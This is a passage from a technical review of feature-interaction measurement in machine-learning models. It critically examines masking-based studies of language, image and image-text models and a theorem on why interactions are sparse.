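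The answer depends on how the averages weight the cells. For the machine with 10% of records in the mixed cells, three rules give three different interactions:

| Conditions | Outcome | Equal weights | Weighted by records | Subtracting conditional averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| one only | 0 | −0.25 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| both | 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 | −0.35 |

*ORACLE* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses equal weights to centre the pairwise tables fitted to a neural network. Choi and colleagues instead weight each column by its own distribution and ignore correlations, which gives the same numbers here. Weighting by records keeps the interaction uncorrelated with any function of one column, the condition Ferrere and colleagues use for correlated features. The interaction then equals the additive model's error and accounts for 9% of the variance.

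The last column is the outcome minus the overall average and the average effect seen among records with each condition, as in conditional masking. Correlation again distorts the result, making the interaction negative in the one cell where the machine fails. Enouen and Liu give a more extreme case, where x₁ and x₂ are always equal and the function is x₁x₂. Each variable alone then receives the full effect, so the interaction appears to be −x₁x₂, which has the wrong sign.

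The number of strong interactions found in a table therefore depends on the purification rule as well as the model. Weighting by records suits questions about prediction, because it measures how much accuracy an additive model would lose on similar data. Equal weights suit questions about the effect of changing one column while leaving the others alone.

### Accurate networks with uninformative interaction maps

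Some neural networks for tabular data learn a graph that links columns, and their designers present the links as interactions. *The Role of Feature Interactions in Graph-Based Tabular Deep Learning* (Dubbeldam, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) tested such graphs on synthetic tables with known links and found that the learned graphs were close to random.

Dubbeldam and colleagues trained four neural networks on synthetic tables with ten columns, including the outcome. Three tables came from normal distributions and three from networks of smooth nonlinear functions. Three of the neural networks had explicit graphs. The fourth was a transformer, and they read its attention weights, which control how strongly it combines columns, as a graph. The AUROC for the links, which is the chance that a true link has a larger weight than a false one, was about 0.5 for all four neural networks, even with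 100,000 training records. BDgraph, a statistical method designed to recover such graphs, scored close to 1 on the normal data.

The networks nevertheless predicted the outcome better than XGBoost in most cases. When training data were scarce, restricting the networks to the true links improved prediction further for three of the four networks, but this advantage shrank as the number of records grew. With enough data, a network can predict well even if its graph is wrong.

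In this study, two columns are linked if they remain dependent when all the others are known, which is different from having a non-additive effect. In the normally distributed data, the best prediction of a column is a weighted sum of the others, so those tables contain links but no interactions in the sense used for GAMs. A network might also combine columns correctly without its averaged attention weights showing it. The study is therefore strong evidence against reading interactions from these weights. Testing whether the networks' predictions contain the wrong interactions would require varying the inputs and measuring the outputs.

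## Interactions in language models

Testing for interactions is easier in a language model than in a table of data, because a researcher can delete any set of words from a prompt and run the model again. Two groups have produced the main measurements, using their own methods. Zhang's group in Shanghai runs a model on every possible way of masking about ten words. The Berkeley group behind SPEX and ProxySPEX masks up to 2,000 words in a text and runs the model on a sample of the possible masks. Both groups report sparse interactions, but they used different models, masks, output scores and bases, so neither has replicated the other's result.

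### All masks of ten words

Zhang and colleagues took 100 sentences on subjects such as global trade and public health, and chose ten words or phrases in each. They used language models from the Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Phi families, with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. For each sentence, they ran the model on all 1,024 ways of masking the chosen words or phrases, recorded the log-odds of the next word, and fitted 2,048 AND and OR terms.

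Across the language, image and 3D-object models in the study, the average number of salient interactions per input ranged from 10.2 to 79.1. Sparsity was about the same in small and large models. The 100 strongest interactions reproduced the outputs on all masks with an R² of 0.997.

That R² is better evidence than the count of salient interactions. Zhang and colleagues set their threshold at 2% of the average change in output between the fully masked input and the whole one. If 79 interactions exceed the threshold, about 1,970 fall below it, and all of them are active when nothing is masked. If these weaker interactions had the same sign and almost reached the threshold, they would add up to 39 times the average output change. If their signs were random and their sizes spread evenly between zero and the threshold, they would typically add up to about half the average output change. The count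 is compatible with both cases, but the R² makes both very unlikely, because it means the surrogate's typical error is only about 5% of the output's standard deviation.

But the R² measures the fit of a surrogate with 100 terms, which include more than the salient interactions. For the model with 10.2 salient interactions, about 90 of the surrogate's terms were too weak to count as salient. The R² is also calculated over the pooled masks of all inputs, so inputs whose outputs vary a lot have the most influence on it.

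The good fit reflects structure in the model, because the 100 largest Fourier coefficients would capture only about 43% of the variance if the 1,024 outputs were random numbers. However, surrogates that include every low-order term also fit well. On film reviews of 8 to 15 words, Kang and colleagues reached an R² of 0.96 with all single words and pairs, and 0.99 with all triples as well. For ten words, these surrogates have 55 and 175 terms besides the constant. The two studies used different models and output scores, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that including every term up to a low order would do nearly as well on ten words as selecting the 100 strongest interactions. The fit with 100 coefficients is therefore weak evidence that only a few of the low-order interactions matter.

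Two other papers from the group put the usual number of interactions at 50 to 150 per input. One of them, *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, supports this with a plot of interactions pooled from 20 inputs. Before plotting, the researchers divided every interaction by the largest one in the pool. If an input's strongest interaction is a tenth of the pool's largest, that input will appear to have almost no interactions, even if hundreds of them are as strong as its strongest.

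### Interactions that models share or lose

The group has also asked which of these interactions are reliable. Lou and colleagues gave the same prompts to pairs of language models and compared the interactions behind their predictions of the same next word. They counted an interaction as shared if they extracted it from both models with the same sign. For each prediction, they found 2 to 22 shared interactions and 58 to 78 that only one model had.

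If two models each had 80 interactions drawn at random from the 2,046 possible ones, about three would coincide, and half of those would have the same sign. The low end of the range is therefore close to chance, while 22 is far above it. Lou and colleagues found that the shared interactions were mostly low-order. With ten words, effects of single words could account for a good part of the overlap. They also picked the predicted word with the best combined ranking in the two models, which favours agreement.

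Lou and colleagues also report that shared interactions account for 61% to 77% of the prediction score among the more advanced models. They calculate this by summing the shared and non-shared effects separately, then comparing the absolute values of the two sums. Positive and negative effects can therefore cancel within each group. Suppose the shared effects are all positive and sum to 3, while the non-shared effects are +6 and −5. The shared effects then account for 3 out of 4, or 75%. Adding up the absolute values of the individual effects instead, so that nothing cancels, gives 3 out of 14, or 21%.

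Lou and colleagues regard the non-shared interactions as similar to noise because they mostly cancel, but they cancel only when the prompt is complete. Suppose words A and B together add 1 to the score, and words A and C together subtract 1. The two effects sum to zero on the whole prompt, but deleting C raises the score by 1. Such interactions affect how the model responds to an edit, even though together they contribute nothing to the original prediction.

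The non-shared interactions may instead come from the Möbius basis, which amplifies small irregularities in a model's outputs. These irregularities would also appear as high-order interactions with mixed signs that differ from model to model. The fit may adjust each output only up to a limit, so it removes only the smallest irregularities. Whether the model learned the non-shared interactions or the basis created them, they make up most of a typical list. A list of 80 interactions for a prompt may include 60 or more that the group itself considers unreliable.

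Fine-tuning changes which interactions a model has. The same study of fine-tuning tracked several Qwen, Llama and Gemma models during fine-tuning on emotion labels, legal questions and general instructions. Within about the first 1,000 training steps, the models lost many interactions. The lost interactions were mostly high-order, their effects almost completely cancelled out, and hardly any of them appeared in a second language model. Few new interactions emerged at this stage, but with further training many new high-order ones appeared, and the gap between training and test loss widened.

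The interactions that lasted throughout training were mostly low-order. In most cases, a second language model shared more than half of them, weighted by strength. Predicting the next word from only the lasting interactions gave a lower test loss than predicting it from only the ones that disappeared, but this comparison does not show how close the lasting interactions come to the full model's performance. The results suggest that sparsity varies during training, and that an overfitted model may have more interactions than it had earlier.

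Lou and colleagues studied single-word predictions and left out larger and closed models because of the cost. The open models in all these studies have at most about 14 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues saw little change between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, but today's leading models are far larger.

### Longer texts

SPEX makes it possible to vary every word of a long text. Kang and colleagues applied it to three tasks. For film reviews, they used DistilBERT, a small classifier, and 20 reviews of each length. They used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters for HotpotQA and for DROP, whose questions require counting, adding or sorting facts in a passage. The features were words in the film reviews and DROP, and whole sentences in HotpotQA. The table compares SPEX with the better of two linear surrogates, which have one coefficient per feature and no interactions.

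| Task and length | Coefficients found by SPEX | R² of SPEX | R² without interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 370 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Film reviews, 32–63 words | 150 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Film reviews, 128–255 words | 114 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Film reviews, 256–511 words | 100 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 77 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
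| DROP, 128–255 words | 59 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 57 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 36 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 108 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 96 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 79 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

The longest reviews provide the best evidence for sparsity in this table. For these reviews, the linear surrogate has a coefficient for every word, more than a thousand in total, and reaches an R² of 0.59. SPEX, which includes interactions, reaches 0.71 with 82 coefficients.

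The table also shows how much of the variance a short list leaves unexplained. On the longest reviews, SPEX explains 12 percentage points more of the variance than single words do and leaves 29% unexplained. On DROP passages of 256 to 511 words, it explains only 4 points more and leaves 52% unexplained. In most rows for texts of more than 100 words, the unexplained share is larger than SPEX's improvement over single words.

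The tiny share of non-zero coefficients that Kang and colleagues cite as a sign of sparsity adds nothing to this evidence, because SPEX's decoding limit would keep the share tiny for any model. With three hashings of 256 bins, SPEX can decode at most 768 sets in one round. A text of 100 words has 2¹⁰⁰ possible coefficients, so even if all 768 attempts succeeded, the share would be only about 6 × 10⁻²⁸.

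### Is the missing variance dense or only hard to find?

As the texts get longer, the lists get shorter and R² falls. If the model's output for long reviews depended on fewer words and interactions, we would expect the shorter lists to fit well. SPEX produces this pattern of fewer terms and a worse fit when it has too few bins for the number of sizeable coefficients.

Three comparisons with exhaustive regression support this explanation. On HotpotQA texts of 16 to 31 sentences, a regression on all sets of up to three sentences reached an R² of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for SPEX. On texts of 32 to 63 sentences, a regression on all single sentences and pairs reached 0.59, and SPEX reached 0.57. On film reviews of 16 to 31 words, a regression on all sets of up to three words reached 0.98, and SPEX reached 0.97. In these cases, SPEX's shorter list of terms missed some variance that low-order terms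 could capture.

In later work on ProxySPEX, Butler and colleagues returned to DistilBERT and reviews of 256 to 512 words, and ran SPEX until its R² exceeded 0.9. The earlier experiment had averaged 0.76 on reviews of nearly the same length, so more sampling can recover much of the variance it left unexplained, at least for this classifier. When Butler and colleagues then kept only some of the coefficients, R² rose steadily with the number kept, which suggests that many weaker terms add to the fit.

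Butler and colleagues ran this test on film reviews and image captions, so it does not show what SPEX misses on DROP and HotpotQA. On those two tasks, ProxySPEX kept improving as they added masks, while a regression on single features levelled off. Some of the remaining variance on those tasks must therefore also come from interactions that a larger sample of masks can reveal.

A function can be both under-sampled and dense. Suppose the missing 29% on the longest reviews were spread equally over 1,000 coefficients. Each would explain about 0.03% of the variance, compared with an average of 0.9% for the 82 that SPEX found. More samples might recover them all. A thousand extra terms would still be a small fraction of the possible sets, but too many for anyone to read as an explanation. The figure of about 200 coefficients for ProxySPEX doesn't rule this out, because it measures how well a shortened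 list matches the trees.

All these R² values describe texts with about half of their words or sentences missing. Butler and colleagues also tested surrogates closer to the original text by using them to choose a few features whose removal should change the output most, then removing those features. Removing the features chosen with ProxySPEX changed the output over 20% more than removing those chosen without interactions. Interactions therefore also matter near the complete text, although a list that omits some important interactions can still be enough to identify the right words to remove.

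Kang and colleagues also edited the text itself in one example, a modified trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people and pulling the lever could cause physical strain because "you haven't yet stretched". They asked a Llama model with 3 billion parameters whether it is true that you should not pull the lever, and it gave the right answer, "true", only 11.8% of the time. SPEX assigned negative effects to many words in the last sentence, even though the risk of strain is another reason not to pull the lever. Deleting that sentence raised the accuracy to 20.8%. The increase agrees with the direction of the effects SPEX found, but the example uses a single prompt and mostly tests the effects of single words.

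### Hierarchy among the interactions

Butler and colleagues used the SPEX results with an R² above 0.9 to examine hierarchy. They took 20 samples from the film-review and image-captioning tasks and looked at the feature sets with the k largest Fourier coefficients, for various values of k. The Direct Subset Rate, which is the share of these sets for which removing one feature gives another set in the top k, was always above 80%. SPEX decodes each set separately, without favouring sets whose subsets it has already found, so its search did not create this pattern.

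Some of the 80% is automatic, however. Removing the only word from a single-word set leaves the empty set, whose coefficient is the constant, so every single word gets a perfect score if the constant is on the list. For example, a list of 100 coefficients made up of the constant, 59 single words, 30 pairs and 10 triples has a Direct Subset Rate of at least 60%, even if no pair or triple has any of its subsets on the list.

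Butler and colleagues report a second, more convincing measure, the staircase rate, which is the share of listed sets that one can build by adding one feature at a time, with every intermediate set also listed. A pair passes if at least one of its two words is listed. In a review of 384 words with 59 of them listed, a random pair would pass about 28% of the time. The measured rate for the whole list was nearly 100%. A stricter measure, which requires all subsets of a set to be listed, fell somewhat as the lists grew longer.

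These rates depend on the Fourier basis. An AND of three words is a single coefficient in the Möbius basis, so it has no hierarchy there. In the Fourier basis, it has coefficients of equal size on all eight subsets of the words, so it gets a perfect score on every test of hierarchy. A high rate is still useful for ProxySPEX, but it does not show that each word has an effect when the others are missing.

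### Does language need high-order interactions?

For short texts, Kang and colleagues could fit every set of features up to a chosen order and so measure how much variance each order adds.

| Task and length | Single features | Up to pairs | Up to triples | Up to four-way | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews, 16–31 words | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.98 | not run | 0.97 |
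| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.72 | not run | 0.67 |

DistilBERT's response to short reviews is mostly additive, and pairwise interactions account for most of the remainder. In the Llama model's response to short HotpotQA texts, single sentences explain only 38% of the variance, and each higher order of interaction adds a substantial amount.

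One can summarise such figures by the average order of the terms, weighted by the variance each explains. This average is closely related to what theorists call sensitivity, which measures how strongly the output reacts when a single feature changes. An additive function has an average order of 1, and the parity of ten words has an average order of 10. For the shortest reviews, the average is about 0.84 × 1 + 0.12 × 2 + 0.03 × 3 + 0.01 × 4, or 1.2. For the shortest HotpotQA texts, the terms up to order four contribute about 1.6. If the remaining 16% of the variance belongs to terms of order five or more, the average is at least 2.4.

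The HotpotQA result also shows that a model can have interactions that the task does not require. According to Kang and colleagues, no question requires more than three sentences to answer. A model that used only those sentences would have no interactions above order three. Yet all terms up to order three explained only 77% of the variance, while SPEX explained 87%, so about a tenth of the variance comes from interactions among four or more sentences. Redundancy could be one cause. If several sentences supply the same fact, the model may respond to an OR of all of them, which has high-order terms in either basis.

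Conversely, language could require interactions that models fail to learn. Each negation in a sentence can reverse its meaning, so the meaning of a sentence with three negations could depend on a three-way parity. Butler and colleagues cite Hahn and Rofin's 2024 work on why sensitive functions are hard for transformers as establishing that transformers have low-order spectra. If such functions are hard for transformers to learn, a low-order response may reflect the limits of the network as well as the simplicity of language. Masking experiments on a transformer cannot separate these two explanations. Separating them would require texts whose correct labels are known for every combination of words.

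### Interactions between attention heads

The same methods can describe interactions among the parts of a model. Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information between words. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 231 multiple-choice questions on American history. Each of the model's 32 layers has 32 heads. They studied three groups of three neighbouring layers (96 heads per group), at the beginning, middle and end of the network.

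A mask in this experiment switches heads off by setting their outputs to zero. The value function is the model's accuracy on 120 of the questions. For each group of layers, Butler and colleagues tested 5,000 random sets of heads, fitted ProxySPEX to the results, and used the surrogate to decide which heads to keep. On the other 111 questions, the reduced models were more accurate than models reduced with a regression on single heads. They were also more accurate than the best of 5,000 randomly reduced models. Interactions thus helped to predict which heads could be removed. The test set is small, though, so one question changes the accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, and the standard error of a single accuracy figure can be almost 5 points.

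Butler and colleagues then divided the surrogate's variance into the effects of single heads, interactions within a layer and interactions across layers. Interactions accounted for a markedly larger share in deeper layers, and most of the increase came from interactions between heads in the same layer, even though each group has 1,488 possible pairs within layers and 3,072 across them. However, these are shares of the surrogate's variance, and Butler and colleagues give no R² for this experiment. If the surrogate misses much of the variance in the model's own response, the shares for that response could be different.

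The masking procedure may also create interactions within layers. After switching off some heads in a layer, Butler and colleagues scale up the combined output of the others to compensate, doubling it if half the heads remain. Suppose a layer had only two heads and each added 1 to the output. The output would be 2 with both heads, 2 with either one alone because the rescaling doubles its contribution, and 0 with neither. The interaction would be 2 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −2, even though the heads' contributions are additive in the original model. The effect is weaker in a layer of 32 heads, because restoring a seventeenth head reduces the contributions of the other sixteen by only about 6%. The rescaling applies at every depth, so it doesn't by itself explain why the interactions grow stronger in later layers. Repeating the experiment without it would show how many of the within-layer interactions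 come from the model rather than the rescaling.

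## Interactions in image and image-text models

A single pixel means little by itself, whereas a word usually means something, and a photograph resized to 224 × 224 pixels, the usual input of an image classifier, has 50,176 pixels. Researchers therefore divide the image into patches and treat each patch as a feature, and how they divide it affects which interactions they find. Suppose a zebra's coat fills two neighbouring patches, and showing either patch or both raises the score for "zebra" by 2. The pair then has an interaction of 2 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −2. If one larger patch covered both, it would have an effect of 2 and there would be no interaction. Hiding a patch is also harder than deleting a word, because a grey square adds new edges and a blurred patch still shows its colour.

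### Photographs, faces and motorbikes

Zhang and colleagues, who took measurements on all masks of ten words, also tested four convolutional image classifiers (VGG-16 and three sizes of ResNet). They used one photograph from each of the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The counts of 10.2 to 79.1 salient interactions and the R² of 0.997 cover these networks too.

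However, only ten of the 25 blocks vary, so the result is weak evidence about interactions among all parts of a photograph. The blocks are also not fully hidden. The researchers hide each one in an early layer of the network, where each location already combines information from nearby pixels, so traces of the block remain in its neighbours.

If interactions work like rules that a network has learned, the same ones should recur in different images. Testing this requires features that correspond across images, since the top-left patch may show hair in one portrait and a wall in another. Zhang and colleagues therefore marked nine parts, such as the nose and each eye, in 50 portraits of people with glasses from the CelebA dataset, and used a ResNet-50 trained to detect glasses. They also used nine parts of 100 motorbikes from ShapeNet, a collection of 3D objects. For these the network was PointNet,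 which classifies an object from a cloud of points on its surface. To hide a part such as the seat, they moved all its points to the centre of the cloud.

For each network, they listed the 100 interactions that were most often salient. On average, this list contained 83.0% of a portrait's salient interactions and 68.7% of a motorbike's. Nine parts allow about 1,020 AND and OR interactions, so 100 chosen at random would cover about 10%. Choosing the most frequent interactions and scoring them on the same images raises coverage even if the salient interactions are random. If each portrait had 30 salient interactions drawn at random, the 100 most frequent would cover about 26%. The measured figures are far higher, which is good evidence that interactions recur across images.

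They are weaker evidence that a few particular interactions matter. A list of 100 can include every individual part and every pair, in both AND and OR form. If most salient interactions involve only one or two parts, such a list would cover most of them even if the network used nearly all the pairs. Ren and colleagues give more specific examples from a related network, PointNet++. The interaction between a motorbike's light and front wheel usually raised the output, while the one between the front wheel, back frame and middle frame usually lowered it.

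Low-order interactions are also more likely to reappear in another network. Zhang and colleagues trained two VGG-16 networks on separate halves of Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, and checked which salient interactions in the first were also salient in the second with the same sign. These shared interactions accounted for over 70% of the total effect for single features, but only about 33% at order six. Some of this decline may occur because Möbius coefficients are noisy at high orders.

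### Patches and words in CLIP

Butler and colleagues studied more features in CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image. They used 50 captioned photographs from the MS-COCO dataset and treated 48 image patches and every word of the caption as features, which gave 60 to 85 features per photograph. The value function was CLIP's contrastive loss, which compares the score of the correct pairing with the scores of other pairings. An interaction can therefore depend on the other photographs and captions as well as the pair being explained.

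CLIP's design makes interactions between patches and words almost unavoidable. The model turns the image and the caption into vectors and uses their dot product as the score. If each patch and each word added its own contribution to its vector, the score would be a sum of products, one for each patch-word pair. With 48 patches and 22 words, there would be 1,056 pairs. No interaction would involve more than two features, but nothing in the design would make most of the pairs negligible.

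Butler and colleagues measured hierarchy using SPEX runs that all had an R² above 0.9, and some of those runs were on these photographs. SPEX, as usually run, finds only low-order sets, so such sets must explain most of the variance across half-masked images and captions. As with the film reviews, R² kept rising with the number of coefficients, so the result supports the claim that the important interactions are low-order more clearly than the claim that there are very few of them. Butler and colleagues also don't separate the variance due to patch-word interactions from that due to interactions within the image or within the caption.

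### Interactions among training images

The features can also be a network's training images. Butler and colleagues used the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A mask removes some of these images, and the value function is the correct class's margin over the other classes when a network trained on the remaining images classifies one test photograph. Every mask requires training a new network. Ilyas and colleagues had already trained 300,000 networks, each on a random half of the images, and Butler and colleagues fitted ProxySPEX to those results for 60 test photographs.

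The method searches for two kinds of interaction between training images. Two images are redundant if their joint influence on the network is smaller than the sum of their separate influences, as with near-duplicates, and synergistic if it is larger. The strongest redundant pairs contained images similar to the test photograph. The synergistic pairs were harder to interpret, and for one photograph of a frog the method returned bird images that were redundant with each other.

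The choice of basis may explain part of this difficulty. Butler and colleagues converted the Fourier coefficients into Möbius coefficients before ranking the pairs. The Möbius coefficient of two training images describes what happens when a network learns from those two images alone. But all the networks in the data learned from about 25,000 images, so the ranking extrapolates far beyond the data. Strong higher-order interactions can distort it, as Butler and colleagues found for the frog.

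This experiment provides examples of interactions but not much evidence of sparsity. Fifty thousand images form about 1.25 billion pairs, and a search for the strongest pair will always find one. Butler and colleagues give no R² for the fitted surrogates, so the share of the variance that the listed interactions leave unexplained is unknown. They also used only 0.38·n·log₂n masks, compared with 2 to 8 times n·log₂n in their other experiments.

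### Classifying photographs from small patches

Another way to test for interactions is to build a network that cannot use some of them and measure its accuracy, as with additive models for tables. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) applies this test to interactions between distant parts of a photograph. Its networks, called BagNets, score each small patch separately for every class and average the scores over all patches. Pixels within a patch can interact in any way, but patches that don't overlap contribute to a class score only additively.

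A BagNet using patches of 33 × 33 pixels, each about 2% of the image, had the correct class among its top five predictions for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. With patches of 17 × 17 pixels, the figure was 80.5%, about the same as for AlexNet, a network from 2012. Long-range interactions can therefore add at most 12.4 percentage points to the 87.6%, and VGG-16, which can use them, reached 90.1%. Top-five accuracy is a lenient measure, though, and long-range interactions may help more when a classifier must distinguish similar breeds of dog with a single prediction.

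This result concerns the range of interactions rather than their order, because the network may combine all 1,089 pixels in a 33 × 33 patch. It also shows that interactions within patches are enough for the task, but other networks may still use long-range ones. Brendel and Bethge tested whether they do by hiding well-separated patches covering about a quarter of each photograph, first one at a time and then all together. If distant patches don't interact, the joint change in a class score equals the sum of the separate changes. For VGG-16, the two were highly correlated when the patches were more than 30 pixels apart, but deeper and more accurate networks showed more interaction.

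The correlation can miss one common kind of interaction. If hiding all the patches together always changed the score by half the sum of the separate changes, the correlation would be 1, even though the patches interacted in every photograph. An R² that compares the joint change directly with the sum would be below 1.

### Removing the interaction between image and text

Hessel and Lee apply a similar restriction to a model that is already trained. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, replace the model's scores with the closest possible sum of a text part and an image part. For a text t and an image v, the new score is

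$$\hat f(t,v)=\frac1N\sum_{j}f(t,v_j)+\frac1N\sum_{i}f(t_i,v)-\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}f(t_i,v_j).$$

The first term is the average score of the text across all N images, the second is the average score of the image across all N texts, and the third is the overall average. This is a functional ANOVA of two features, the whole text and the whole image, without their interaction. For example, suppose there are two photographs, each with one matching caption, and a model scores a pair 1 if it matches and 0 otherwise. All the averages are 0.5, so the new score is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 for every pair, whether or not the caption matches the photograph.

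Hessel and Lee first tried this on two sets of questions about images, VQA 2.0 and GQA, whose designers had balanced them so that neither the question nor the image alone would be enough to answer. They then tried it on seven tasks that were based on social media posts and lacked this balancing. The table shows results, in percent, for both question sets and four of the seven tasks.

| Task and measure | Constant prediction | Full model | No image-text interaction |
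|---|---|---|---|
| VQA 2.0, accuracy | 23.4 | 70.3 | 40.5 |
| GQA, accuracy | 18.1 | 60.3 | 41.0 |
| Twitter sentiment, accuracy | 66.2 | 80.9 | 80.7 |
| Reddit popularity, accuracy | 50.0 | 64.2 | 64.1 |
| Instagram intent, AUROC | 50.0 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Twitter image-text relation, F1 score | 17.2 | 53.4 | 51.0 |

When the image-text interactions were removed, LXMERT, a transformer for images and text, lost 30 points on VQA 2.0 and 19 on GQA. On six of the seven social media tasks, the best model lost almost nothing. On Twitter sentiment, the best model beat a linear model without interactions, which reached 76.1%, by almost five points. It kept that lead without the image-text interactions, so the lead must come from better use of the text or the image separately. Comparing only the two models' scores would have suggested that the lead came from combining image and text.

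Hessel and Lee warn against concluding that the tasks themselves are additive. If an image and a text each have one yes-or-no feature, a sum can reproduce 14 of the 16 possible logical rules. They also sampled over five million random rules for images and texts with three such features each, and found none that a sum could reproduce exactly. The models may instead have failed to learn useful interactions, especially since most of the tasks had only about 600 to 4,000 examples. That explanation is less convincing for Reddit popularity, which had 87,200 examples.

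LXMERT is now an old model, and the CLIP experiment is more recent evidence that interactions improve the fit to an image-text model's output. Hessel and Lee measure whether the interaction between image and text improves accuracy, whereas Butler and colleagues measure variance across masks, including interactions within the image. A model can have many interactions that change its scores without changing its answers.

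### Strong interactions in nearly blank and nearly complete images

One finding seems to conflict with the evidence for low-order interactions. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs*, report that networks readily learn very simple and very complex interactions but have difficulty with those in between. They cut each image into 256 patches and measured how strongly two patches i and j interact when m other patches are visible:

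$$I^{(m)}(i,j)=\operatorname*{average}_{|S|=m}\big[v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)\big].$$

In AlexNet, VGG-16 and several ResNets, the average size of this quantity was large when fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the patches were visible, and small when about 50% were. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) found the same U-shaped curve in five vision transformers, including ViT and Swin, and in networks for point clouds and text. The curve appeared early in training and persisted.

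Deng and colleagues use "order" for m, the number of other patches visible around a pair i and j, rather than for the number of patches that interact. In terms of Möbius coefficients, a set containing i, j and r other patches contributes to I⁽ᵐ⁾ only when all r are visible. A purely pairwise interaction therefore has the same strength at every m. Suppose a pair has a coefficient of 1 and the three-way interactions that include it add up to −2. Then I⁽ᵐ⁾ is 1 when no other patch is visible, 0 when half are and −1 when all are, so its absolute value forms a U. A network whose interactions involve at most three patches can therefore produce this curve.

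A U can also appear when there is no structure. If the outputs for different masks were independent random numbers, averaging over more contexts would bring I⁽ᵐ⁾ closer to zero. With 12 features, as in one of the tables Deng and colleagues used, there is one context at each end and 252 in the middle, so the typical strength in the middle would be 1/√252, or 6%, of that at the ends. In their 2025 paper, Deng and colleagues explain the curve with a similar calculation, applied to the gradients that train the network. To match the measured curves, they replace the number of patches with a much smaller number, arguing that a network's features are redundant, so the match supports the theory less than it appears to.

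But training can also change the curve, so averaging does not fully explain it. When Deng and colleagues added terms to the training objective that encouraged or suppressed interactions at chosen values of m, the curves changed accordingly. Networks that relied on interactions with few visible patches generalised better and were harder to fool with small, deliberate changes to the image, while those that relied on interactions with many visible patches fitted the training data better and captured more of the image's structure.

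This finding affects how to interpret R². A pair's Fourier coefficient is a quarter of its average interaction over random masks. With 256 patches, nearly all such masks leave about half the image visible, which is where Deng and colleagues found the weakest average interactions. A surrogate with few pairwise terms may therefore fit half-masked images well but miss strong interactions in the complete photograph. Alternatively, the interactions may also be strong on half-masked images, but with signs that depend on which other patches are visible. They would then cancel in the average and appear as higher-order Fourier terms. Measuring how much a pair's interaction varies between contexts of the same size would distinguish the two cases.

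## Why trained models might have sparse interactions, and when they do not

Measurements on particular networks cannot show that other networks will also have sparse interactions, but a theorem could if it derived sparsity from conditions that are easy to check. Ren and colleagues presented such a theorem at ICLR 2024. They attribute sparsity to the task rather than the architecture, and argue that if a task requires a network to cope with partly hidden inputs, the trained network will usually have few interactions.

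### Three conditions on the masked response

The theorem concerns the Möbius coefficients of the log-odds. Let ū(m) be the average rise in the output, compared with the fully masked input, over all masks that keep exactly m of the n features. The conditions are:

- No interaction involves more than M features.
- ū(m) never falls as m increases.
- For some constant p, ū(m′) ≥ (m′/m)ᵖ ū(m) whenever m′ ≤ m.

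The third condition limits how fast the output falls as features are masked. With half the features masked, at least 50% of the average rise must remain if p = 1, 35% if p = 1.5, and 0.1% if p = 10.

The proof starts by adding up all the coefficients of each order k. Call this sum A⁽ᵏ⁾. The average outputs depend on the coefficients only through these sums:

$$\bar u(m)=\sum_{k=1}^{M}A^{(k)}\,w_{m,k},\qquad w_{m,k}=\frac{m(m-1)\cdots(m-k+1)}{n(n-1)\cdots(n-k+1)}.$$

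The weight w is the chance that a random mask keeping m features contains a given set of k features. For a pair, it is 22% when the mask keeps five of ten features. The second and third conditions keep ū(m) between 0 and mᵖū(1). Because these averages are bounded, the sums are too, and Ren and colleagues conclude that A⁽ᵏ⁾ grows no faster than n to the power p + δ, where δ is a correction.

The last step goes from a sum to a count. Suppose the three-way interactions sum to 6, and positive and negative effects cancel so much that this is only 30% of their total absolute size. The total absolute size is then 6/0.3 = 20, so at most 40 of them can reach a threshold of 0.5. In general, the number of salient interactions of order k is at most

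$$R^{(k)}\le\frac{|A^{(k)}|}{\tau\,|\eta^{(k)}|},$$

where τ is the threshold and η⁽ᵏ⁾ is the share that survives cancellation.

### What the conditions fail to exclude

The correction δ can be large because its limit involves dividing by a quantity λ, and the proof shows only that λ is not zero. If M stays fixed while n grows, standard results on polynomials keep A⁽ᵏ⁾ below a constant times nᵖū(1), but that constant can grow exponentially with M.

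In their experiments, Ren and colleagues set M to 9 with ten features, so the first condition excludes only one of the 1,023 possible interactions, the one of order ten. An OR of nine of the ten features has no interaction of that order. Its average output is 0 with no features kept, 0.9 with one kept and 1 with two or more, which satisfies the third condition for any p of at least 0.16. The function meets all three conditions, yet it has 511 non-zero Möbius coefficients, all of size 1. The theorem still holds, because at a threshold of 5% its limit for this function is 10,220 interactions, about ten times the number possible.

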